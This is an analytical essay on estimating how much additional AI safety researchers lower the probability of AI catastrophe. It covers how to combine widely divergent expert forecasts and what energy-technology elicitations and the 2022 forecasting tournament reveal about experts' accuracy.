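Both figures appeared in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The paper proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. One is to have independent assessors estimate the risk at each company and to set a legal limit on that risk. To illustrate this, the paper supposes that the assessors estimate a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and around 40% under the new rules. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says that its authors are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

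No real assessor gave the figures. Gan interprets the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and describes this as a modelling choice, but the figure was about the proposed rules, not a pause. The rules would also give companies reasons to choose safer designs, monitor their AI systems more closely and withdraw any that misbehaved. Gan therefore attributes everything the rules would achieve to safety research.

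The timing also differs. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research, whereas Gan's pause comes at the start.

The 75% seems to have a second source. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at five levels of political will. The estimates range from 7%, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, to 75%, with almost no dedicated effort. Gan cites the essay only for the 75%, but Gan's scenario pairs that risk with 5% of computing power spent on safety, which is much more than almost no effort. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure should therefore start below 75%. The two sources are also not independent, since Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published a month before its paper on slowing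 development.

*AI 2040* has estimates by its co-author Eli Lifland that allow a check on Gan's method (reproduced in Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). For each of several plans, Lifland estimated the time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over, and the probability that the world would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. The last column of the table applies Gan's reasoning to these estimates, ignoring any hazard in the added months. It shows how much of the hazard each extra month must remove to explain the difference in takeover risk from Plan D, a race at nearly full speed.

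| Plan | Time | Risk of takeover | Hazard removed per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 1 year | 75% | – |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 29% |
| C+: the US also regulates its own companies | 1.5 years | 55% | 9% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI projects by cyber means | 2 years | 50% | 6% |
| B: the US sabotages them by physical means | 3 years | 50% | 3% |
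| A: countries agree on a slowdown and verify it | 6 years | 28% | 2% |

The figures in the last column vary by a factor of more than ten, but they would all be the same if safety research had one fixed productivity and nothing else mattered. Plan C lowers the risk by 15 points with hardly any extra time, so most of that gain must come from how much effort the company puts into safety and how carefully it proceeds. In Plan A, the later years seem to add much less than the first ones. Gan's 8% is close to the figure for Plan C+, but applying the same method to another pair of plans could have made safety research look several times more or less productive.

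Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, and an earlier exercise suggests how much another judge's might differ. For the same imaginary AI company following the same strategy, he estimated a 25% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, while his co-author estimated 56%. One supporter of Plan A has since described an attempt to survey people in the field on how the chance of success rises with years of extra time. Such a survey would at least replace an illustrative example with several people's opinions.

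### From time and computing power to people

Dividing the effect of the pause by the number of researchers gives a simple but questionable estimate. A fall from 75% to 40% is 350,000 microdooms, and a field of 1,100 people does 1,100 researcher-years of work in 12 months. That comes to 318 microdooms per researcher-year, more than ten times the highest estimate in the previous section.

The division attributes everything that happens in a year to researchers, including benefits that doubling the staff would not provide. During a pause, governments can pass laws, companies can improve their security, and AI agents can run experiments day and night. Research that has to happen in sequence also gets further.

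Converting the effect of computing power into the effect of people is no easier, because Gan's formula describes what happens when safety gets more chips and has no term for staff. The calculation also needs the percentage by which learning speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1%. The table shows the effect of adding one researcher to a field of 1,100 for all 18 months of Gan's scenario.

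| Faster learning from 1% more researchers | Microdooms at 25% risk | Microdooms at 75% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 13 | 21 |
| 0.15% | 40 | 64 |
| 1% | 264 | 424 |

The middle row matches the earlier example, in which one person's day of work accompanies 5.7 days of work by AI agents and the supply of agents is fixed. The bottom row assumes that research output grows in proportion to staff, which would require a matching increase in agents and computing power. Nobody asked the AI Futures Project or Greenblatt about this percentage, yet it changes the answer by a factor of 20. It may be a good survey question, since research managers have seen how output changes when a team grows.

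The model also describes a single company. Most of the 1,100 people counted work elsewhere, and nearly half do non-technical work that would affect the risk in other ways, such as by making a pause more likely. The field will probably also be larger during the 18 months that Gan models, which lowers the figure for each person.

### Forecasts with and without a safeguard

Experts can also estimate the risk with and without a specific measure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to do this for AI and biological risk. Participants estimated the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again assuming that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and then estimated how much safeguards would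 reduce it.

| Situation | Experts' median annual probability |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models included measures to stop users from getting around their restrictions. Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity. Together, the measures remove 1.1 percentage points a year, which is 73% of the total risk, or 92% of the part that AI adds. Both percentages are fair descriptions, so anyone reporting the result has to say which one they are using. Subtracting the medians doesn't give the median estimate of the reduction, because a different expert may be in the middle each time. The organisers of a future study should calculate the reduction for each expert and then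 take the median.

This kind of question has clear advantages over the doubling question. People who study DNA synthesis know roughly which orders a screening rule would catch, and the condition about the test specifies how capable the AI is. The institute's chief executive has said that decision-makers often find forecasts about the effects of policies the most helpful. He also reported that experts and superforecasters tend to agree fairly well on biological risk from AI, but not on extinction. People can probably agree more easily on an outcome this specific.

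To convert a safeguard's effect on risk into a researcher's effect, someone has to estimate how much sooner or more likely the added people would make the safeguard. Suppose 20 people work for two years to prepare a screening law, and bring both safeguards forward by one month on average. That lowers the probability of an epidemic by about 920 in a million, or 23 in a million for each of the 40 researcher-years. The one-month estimate is a guess, and the real effect could easily be a day or zero. Laws often pass because of an accident or an election, and it's hard to tell afterwards what the preparation contributed.

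The 23 in a million must also be converted into microdooms, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would leave nearly everyone alive. If one such epidemic in 1,000 led to human extinction, each researcher-year would avert 0.02 microdooms, and if one in ten did, it would avert 2.3. People make this step very differently, as the institute's earlier project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk shows. The worried group's median was 32% for a disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years and 20% for an existential catastrophe, so they thought the worse outcome about 60% as likely as the milder one. The sceptics' medians were 1% and 0.12%, a ratio of about an eighth.

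Most estimates of AI catastrophe are mainly about losing control of AI, for which there is no safeguard as concrete as DNA screening. But the AI Futures Project proposes some rules that a forecaster could judge. One would make companies use at least 25% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Another would bar them from using AI models less than nine months old to develop new ones. A panel could estimate the risk with and without each rule. The organiser would then ask people who work on policy how much a larger field would raise the chance that governments adopt each rule, and ask technical researchers how much better the first rule would work with more people to do the safety research it requires.

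## Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose five experts estimate how far doubling the safety field would lower the probability of AI catastrophe, and their answers, in percentage points, are 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5. The mean is 1.2, the median is 0.1, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 0.055. Divided among 1,100 added researchers, these averages come to about 11, 0.9 and 0.5 microdooms each. The organiser's choice of average can therefore change the apparent value of a researcher 22-fold.

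The table shows what happens to each average when one expert gives a different answer.

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| The highest expert says 10 instead of 5 | 2.22 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| The lowest expert says 0.0000001 instead of 0.0001 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| The lowest expert says 0 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The lowest expert says −1, a rise in risk | 1.02 | 0.1 | undefined |

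*All figures are in percentage points.*

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which supplies 5 of the 6.11 points in the sum, or 82%. If the other four respondents had answered zero, the mean would still be 1 point.

### What speaks for each average

The mean is the right choice for a funder who thinks that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. The expected number of lives saved is proportional to the reduction in risk, so a one-in-five chance of a five-point reduction is worth a lot, whatever the other four experts estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the mean on similar grounds.

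A reader of the essay replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people estimate the chance of winning with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth person estimates it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader then described a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and get tiny numbers, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

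The numbers are the same in both cases, so an organiser has to read the reasons behind the highest estimate before relying on the mean. A funder who reads them, gives that estimate only a 2% chance of being right and splits the other 98% equally among the other four would expect a reduction of 0.37 points instead of 1.2.

The geometric mean suits errors that multiply. If one person's answer is 100 times too high and another's is 100 times too low, the errors cancel. To combine probabilities, forecasters usually take the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that this method beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters.

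On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122 (lower is better). Without the weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of average. But Metaculus forecasters gave probabilities between 1% and 99%, so these results are weak evidence about how to combine answers near one in a million.

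The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

The median protects the result from a misread question or a joke answer, and it works with zeros and negative numbers. However, it doesn't reflect how large the other answers are. If three of the five experts say zero and two say five points, the median is zero, though a funder would surely want to know about those two.

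A funder calculating the cost per microdoom should also average the experts' estimates of risk reduction before dividing, because the money buys an expected reduction in risk. Suppose doubling the field costs $10 billion, roughly 30 years of salaries for 1,100 people at $300,000 a year. Dividing that cost by the mean reduction gives about $820,000 per microdoom. Calculating the cost per microdoom for each of the five experts and then averaging gives $2 billion, because the lowest expert expects the doubling to avert only one microdoom. A funder willing to pay up to $3 million per microdoom would fund the doubling under the first method and reject it under the second.

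None of these averages works when each expert has different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which everyone starts at 50% and two experts independently find evidence that lowers each of their estimates to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would estimate 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. One safety researcher may know why a technical project stalled, and another may know why a company ignored its results. They need to share what they know before anyone averages their answers.

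### Zeros and negative answers

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts usually drop zeros or replace them with a small number. The geometric mean of the five experts' answers is 0.055 points. If the lowest answer were zero instead, dropping it would give 0.27 points, and replacing it with one in a quadrillion, as in one chart of the 2022 tournament's answers, would give 0.0009.

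*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people, changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. This change may do little harm when most answers are between 10% and 90%. In the five-expert example, the same change would give a combined estimate of 0.35 points, so an expert who thinks added researchers achieve nothing would raise it.

Negative answers, which mean that added researchers would raise the risk, are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number and the product no longer shows the harm. An organiser who wants to use the geometric mean of odds can combine the experts' estimates of the risk with the present field, do the same for the risk with a doubled field, and subtract the second result from the first. Suppose one expert thinks a doubling lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, and another thinks it raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.101%. The combined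 risk falls from 3.07% to 2.80%, a reduction of 0.27 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if the organiser takes the arithmetic mean of the two experts' reductions.

### How far apart the tournament's answers were

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed even more than the five imaginary experts. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. If there is a correct figure, at least one of those two estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 600. When an analyst converted the answers to yearly risks, the mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The choice of average again changed the result, here by a factor of up to 22.

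Much of the spread was within groups. The highest answer from a superforecaster was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Of the 29 AI experts, 27 gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. The two groups' medians differed only eightfold. For extinction by 2030, however, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters'.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who is sceptical of these estimates, tries to explain their spread in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but nothing similar limits a guess about extinction. Many people also build their estimate by multiplying uncertain probabilities for several steps, so their errors multiply too.

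People can also go wrong by trying to be modest. In one of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of an eruption at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Someone who puts the effect of doubling the safety field at 5% may be reasoning the same way.

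*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) goes further by applying the optimizer's curse, which is that when people rank options by uncertain estimates, they have usually overestimated the top one. In titotal's simulation, an evaluator ranks 100 threats whose true probabilities are mostly between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. The estimates are typically off by up to a factor of 100 in either direction. The evaluator typically overestimates the top-ranked threat by a factor of more than 50,000.

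One reader objected that titotal's result followed from the model's settings, which assumed that true risks differ little and errors differ enormously. titotal reran the model with smaller errors and more varied risks, and the typical overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another reader pointed out that the model almost rules out high-probability threats and gives the evaluator no way to learn from evidence. The second reader also rejected titotal's suggestion that one early overestimate of AI risk spread through a close-knit community, arguing that many people had identified the danger separately, often before anyone ranked it.

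The direction of the bias is well established, but the factor of 50,000 depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Funders should still take the bias seriously. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top-ranked cause remains the best choice even though its estimate is too high. But when some are much more uncertain than others, as when a foundation compares safety research with malaria nets, a cause with a lower but better-supported estimate may be the better choice.

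### Splitting the disagreement in two

The five experts might have reached their answers like this:

| Expert | Baseline risk | Relative reduction from a doubling | Absolute reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| C | 2% | 5% | 0.1 |
| D | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| E | 50% | 10% | 5 |

Expert E's final answer is 50,000 times expert A's because E's baseline risk is 5,000 times as high and E's relative reduction is 10 times as large. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and debating the value of research would not resolve that part.

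For a whole panel, the organiser can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Writing *b* for the baseline and *r* for the relative reduction,

variance of log(*b* × *r*) = variance of log *b* + variance of log *r* + 2 × covariance of log *b* and log *r*

In this example, the baseline accounts for about 61% of the variance and the relative reduction for 6%. The remaining third comes from the covariance, because experts who see the most risk also expect research to reduce it by the largest proportion. This calculation works only with positive answers, so the organiser has to report zeros and negative answers separately.

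The published estimates seem to show the same pattern. The relative reductions stated per doubling, or convertible to that form, range from 0.5% to 10%, a factor of 20, while the tournament's baselines differ by a factor of almost 400,000 even without the top and bottom 5%. But the narrower range is only weak evidence that people roughly agree about what research achieves, because the relative reductions come from three or four people and the baselines from 163. If the logarithms of people's answers followed a bell curve, three people picked at random would typically span less than a third as many orders of magnitude as 163 people.

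The few sources aren't independent either, since Hazem took his 5% from the 2022 comment. titotal describes how such copying can create a false consensus. If a prominent thinker says 5% and others anchor on it or defer to it, 5% can soon become the moderate position, though a first guess of 0.1% could have become the norm just as easily. People who think safety research is useless or harmful have rarely published a figure, so a proper survey would probably find a much wider range, including zeros and negative numbers.

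### Multiplying before averaging

Multiplying each expert's baseline by that expert's own relative reduction, and then averaging the results, gives an average reduction of 1.22 percentage points in the example. Averaging the baselines (14.6%) and the relative reductions (4.4%) separately and then multiplying gives only 0.64 points. This second figure is too low because it applies the group's average relative reduction to expert E's high baseline, when E expects a larger relative reduction than anyone else.

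The error can also go the other way. Suppose we pair the same ten numbers differently, so that the expert with the 50% baseline expects a relative reduction of only 1%, and the expert with the 0.01% baseline expects 10%. This would make sense if pessimists think the problem is too hard for a larger field to make much difference.

| Who expects the most from research | Average baseline × average relative reduction | Average of each person's product |
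|---|---|---|
| People who see the most risk | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| People who see the least risk | 0.64 | 0.17 |

*The last two columns are in percentage points.*

The two averages are the same in both rows, but the expected reduction differs sevenfold. If an organiser publishes only the averages, readers can't tell these panels apart. Geometric means don't have this problem, because they give 0.055 whether you multiply before or after averaging. With medians the order can matter, although in the original example they happen to give 0.1 both ways.

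*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey in which respondents gave probabilities for six steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, such as whether safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones. The product of the six average answers was 18.7%, but when the survey asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%. Among respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Correlated answers may explain some of the gap, but respondents' direct answers may also differ from the product of their own six probabilities.

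The essay also treats the survey answers as a range of possible values for each step. Because one low value makes the whole product low, it concludes that the true risk is probably under 3%. Erik Jenner objected that some respondents always answer near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, or forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If a few such answers are too low, the final figure will be far too low. The doubling question could have the same problem if an organiser split the relative reduction into many steps, such as whether new researchers find supervisors, produce results and persuade companies to use them.

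### Weighting experts by their performance

So far every expert has counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions that only the organiser knows the answers to. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

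Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as much by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can win by giving ranges that cover everything. The weight is

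weight = calibration score × information score

and it falls to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen threshold.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the low value, four fall between low and middle, five fall between middle and high, and none fall above high, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert is overconfident, with three true values below the low value, two in each of the middle ranges and three above the high value, and scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets almost 200 times the weight.

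Such strong weights can make the result depend on one or two people. The panel's mean would be 2.6 points if only experts C and E passed the test and received equal weight, but 0.055 if only B and C did. This would be fine if the test showed who understands the effect of safety research, but good test questions are hard to find. An organiser could ask how many people a training programme will place in research jobs next year, or how much a new technique will reduce a model's misbehaviour in an evaluation. Someone could answer these well without knowing how much a larger field would lower the risk of catastrophe.

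Among the tournament's experts, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and forecasts of long-term risk. Weighting experts by their near-term accuracy would therefore have changed the combined estimate mostly by chance. Performance weights would be more useful for intermediate quantities, such as how much doubling a field's staff raises its output, because other fields can supply test questions with known answers.

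### Finding out why people disagree

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) asks why the tournament's experts and superforecasters were persuaded so little by each other's estimates. The institute later ran a project with 22 people to try to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the concerned and sceptical groups by only about one percentage point.

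The two groups agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of outcomes over that period, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups therefore disagree partly about timing, which also affects how much researchers hired now could achieve.

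The institute has also tested a way of finding questions that would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of AI extinction risk, and turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their risk estimate would be if it did or didn't happen. A question scores highly if its answer could change the estimate a lot and both answers are reasonably likely.

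The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, still scored only 6% of the maximum. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms like this one, while the experts also wanted to know whether AI developers had solved alignment. The samples were small. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or prior opinion explains the difference.

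An organiser could use the same approach for the relative reduction. Suppose a safety researcher expects doubling the number of researchers to remove 10% of the risk, and a sceptic expects it to remove 1%. The organiser asks each of them whether, by 2030, three leading AI companies will adopt a safety method that outside researchers developed.

| | Chance of yes | Relative reduction if yes | Relative reduction if no | Present answer |
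|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 50% | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Each person's two conditional answers, weighted by how likely that person thinks each result is, must average to their present answer. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. The researcher's present answer is ten times the sceptic's. It would be less than five times the sceptic's after a yes and 12 times after a no. The two would know in advance that a yes should bring their answers closer, and that part of their disagreement is about whether companies use outside research.

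### What to publish

The organiser should publish every respondent's answers, keeping each person's baseline and relative reduction together so that readers can multiply them before averaging. The answers can be anonymous, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files, which give the forecasts of each of the project's 22 participants under an alias, marked as concerned or sceptical. The files also include the analysis code, so readers can try a different average from the institute's.

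Each group also needs its own chart. Half the superforecasters' answers about AI extinction fall between 0% and 0.38%, and on an ordinary percentage scale one in a thousand looks the same as one in a billion. A logarithmic scale separates such answers but cannot show zero or negative numbers, so the organiser should give the number of those in boxes beside the chart.

The summary should give several averages and say how much of the mean comes from the highest respondent. For the five experts, it could read:

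Five experts estimated how much doubling the AI safety field would lower the probability of catastrophe. Their answers ranged from 0.0001 to 5 percentage points, with a mean of 1.2, a median of 0.1 and a geometric mean of 0.055. The highest answer accounts for 82% of the mean, which would be 0.28 without it. The experts' estimates of baseline risk differed by a factor of 5,000, and their estimates of the relative reduction differed by a factor of 10. Nobody answered zero or expected the risk to rise.

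## How well experts have forecast what research would achieve

A panel's forecast of what doubling the safety field would achieve can never be checked against what happens, so the closest test is how well experts have done on similar questions with known answers. Energy research is the best precedent, because governments wanted to know what their research budgets would achieve, and analysts asked specialists to forecast costs at several levels of spending. Outcomes are also now known for some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts about AI.

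### Reactor costs under different research budgets

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies in which 67 experts estimated what it would cost to build a nuclear reactor in 2030. Harvard University questioned 25 of the experts, the Italian research institute Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei questioned 30, and Carnegie Mellon University questioned 12. For each type of reactor, the experts gave a middle estimate, a low value with a 10% chance that the cost would be lower, and a high value with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

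In all three studies, experts gave estimates for public research spending at its current level. In the Harvard and Italian studies, they also gave estimates for three larger budgets, based on an amount each expert recommended. The table shows how the middle estimates changed, after allowing for reactor type and the experts' backgrounds.

| Public research spending per year | Expected cost in 2030 |
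|---|---|
| Current level, or half the recommended amount | Starting point |
| Recommended amount (1.5 to 20 times the current level) | About 14% lower |
| Ten times the recommended amount | About 22% lower |

Multiplying the recommended budget by ten lowers the expected cost by only another eight points, or about 3% per doubling. Díaz Anadón and colleagues also fitted a single curve to all the budgets:

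expected cost = constant × spending^(−0.084)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the safety field, with 0.084 in place of k. The paper describes the result as an 8% fall in cost per doubling, an approximation that works only for small changes. On its curve, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.084), or 0.943, a fall of just under 6%. The closeness to Hazem's 5% is a coincidence, since reactor costs are not evidence about AI risk. But the nuclear experts, like most people who have thought about safety research, expected returns to diminish.

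The middle estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt of capacity, a factor of 28, across all reactor types and budgets. That range is narrow compared with the range of the tournament's answers about AI extinction, probably because everyone knew roughly what a reactor costs today. But the gap between an expert's low and high values averaged 58% of the middle estimate, about ten times the effect the experts expected from doubling the budget. Larger budgets did not narrow the gap.

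An expert's background also affected the forecast more than a doubling of research spending did. Industry experts expected costs about 32% higher than academics did, and American experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did. Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour and permits, and that Europeans had recently seen reactor projects go over budget. On the fitted curve, research spending would have to rise about 40-fold to lower the expected cost by as much as the gap between industry experts and academics. If the same pattern holds for AI, safety researchers will expect more from their work than will the engineers who would have to build it into products.

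*Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, by Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, reports that nuclear experts almost unanimously recommended a large increase in spending on their field, generally to two or three times the level at the time. Most expected this to reduce reactor costs only modestly, but hoped it would improve safety, waste management and the use of uranium. AI safety researchers who call for a larger field may also have other benefits in mind, so their call doesn't show that they expect a large fall in the risk of catastrophe.

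Analysts have run similar studies on solar power, biofuels, carbon capture and other technologies. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues review studies of 3 to 163 experts each and find that research spending usually has a small effect compared with the experts' uncertainty. The size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis. In one they cite, moving from a low to a high budget lowers the median cost by roughly 4% for solar and 1% for nuclear. *Too Early to Pick Winners* combines three sets of elicitations and reports reductions of around 20% for most technologies. The budgets differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but someone looking for a typical effect of energy research could easily use either.

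Very few of the energy studies included a question about what would happen if governments cut research sharply. They therefore provide little evidence on whether experts find it easier to judge a cut than an increase, which is the assumption behind Taylor's question about halving the safety field.

### What energy actually cost

By 2019 enough time had passed to check some of the forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts, and simple statistical models that extend past trends, with the actual costs of six technologies. Some of the models use Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and others use Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

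The models did better. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the actual cost, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The researchers' summary, CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, adds that the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods' middle estimates were too high in five cases out of six. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general, because they studied few technologies, whose costs tend to move together, and had at most ten years of data.

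Most of the solar power elicitations took place before 2010, when prices began to fall rapidly, and the experts did not foresee the change. They expected costs to fall at about the long-run historical rate. Verdolini and colleagues suggested that the experts may have missed a lasting change in the trend, or that they may have judged the long-run rate correctly and the rapid fall was a temporary deviation from it.

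A large panel did not produce accurate forecasts for wind power. Costs fell much faster than the 163 experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower. In five years, the experts' forecasts had changed by far more than most of them would have expected from a doubling of research.

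These comparisons test forecasts of cost, but not forecasts of how much research would reduce it. Suppose an expert predicted that solar panels would cost $100 with the existing budget and $94 with twice as much, and they ended up costing $50 with the existing budget. The cost forecast was twice the actual cost. The predicted 6% reduction from doubling the budget could still be right, or it could be far too high or too low, because nobody saw what the larger budget would have done. For AI, this is like being able to test forecasts of the baseline risk but not of the relative reduction.

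Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than expected mainly because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector. Baseline AI risk could likewise turn out lower than a panel expects if governments or companies respond well, which might leave added researchers with less to do.

Energy costs are also much easier to forecast than catastrophe, for three reasons. They are continuous, so analysts can measure how far off a forecast was. Anyone can observe them every year. And there are many energy technologies, so analysts can learn that experts' ranges are usually too narrow and tell the next panel to widen them. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, can't be observed if researchers prevent it, and would happen at most once. Safety researchers, who get less feedback than energy experts, are probably overconfident too. But their errors may not run in the same direction,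 since experts' excessive pessimism about the price of solar panels is no reason to think that people are too pessimistic about AI.

Because experts are weak at forecasting costs, more recent work asks them easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew the actual costs when they ran the test.

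Someone could try the same approach with safety research by asking researchers how much of their work has to happen in sequence and how many supervisors it needs, then looking up what happened when similar fields added staff. That could give a better estimate of how much additional research would come from doubling the number of researchers. But Sievert and colleagues could match their ratings to decades of recorded costs, and no one has comparable records of how much different fields reduced the risk of catastrophe.

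### The AI forecasts from 2022

The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary school students.

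| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, though not well. How much better depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, we would multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities for each outcome, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. In that case the results favour the experts by only two or three to one.

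In the institute's data, accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so this is not evidence for the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it is dangerous. Faster progress affects the value of a researcher mainly by leaving less time before dangerous systems arrive. In the earlier calculation, an extra researcher-year averted four times as much risk if those systems arrived after 6,000 researcher-years instead of 24,000. People who underestimated AI progress may therefore have underestimated the value of each year of work, provided the work can still be finished in time.

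The same participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Because experts were too pessimistic about solar, wind and AI but too optimistic about these two technologies, an organiser has no standard correction to apply to forecasts of what research will achieve.

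Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It was slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and no better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

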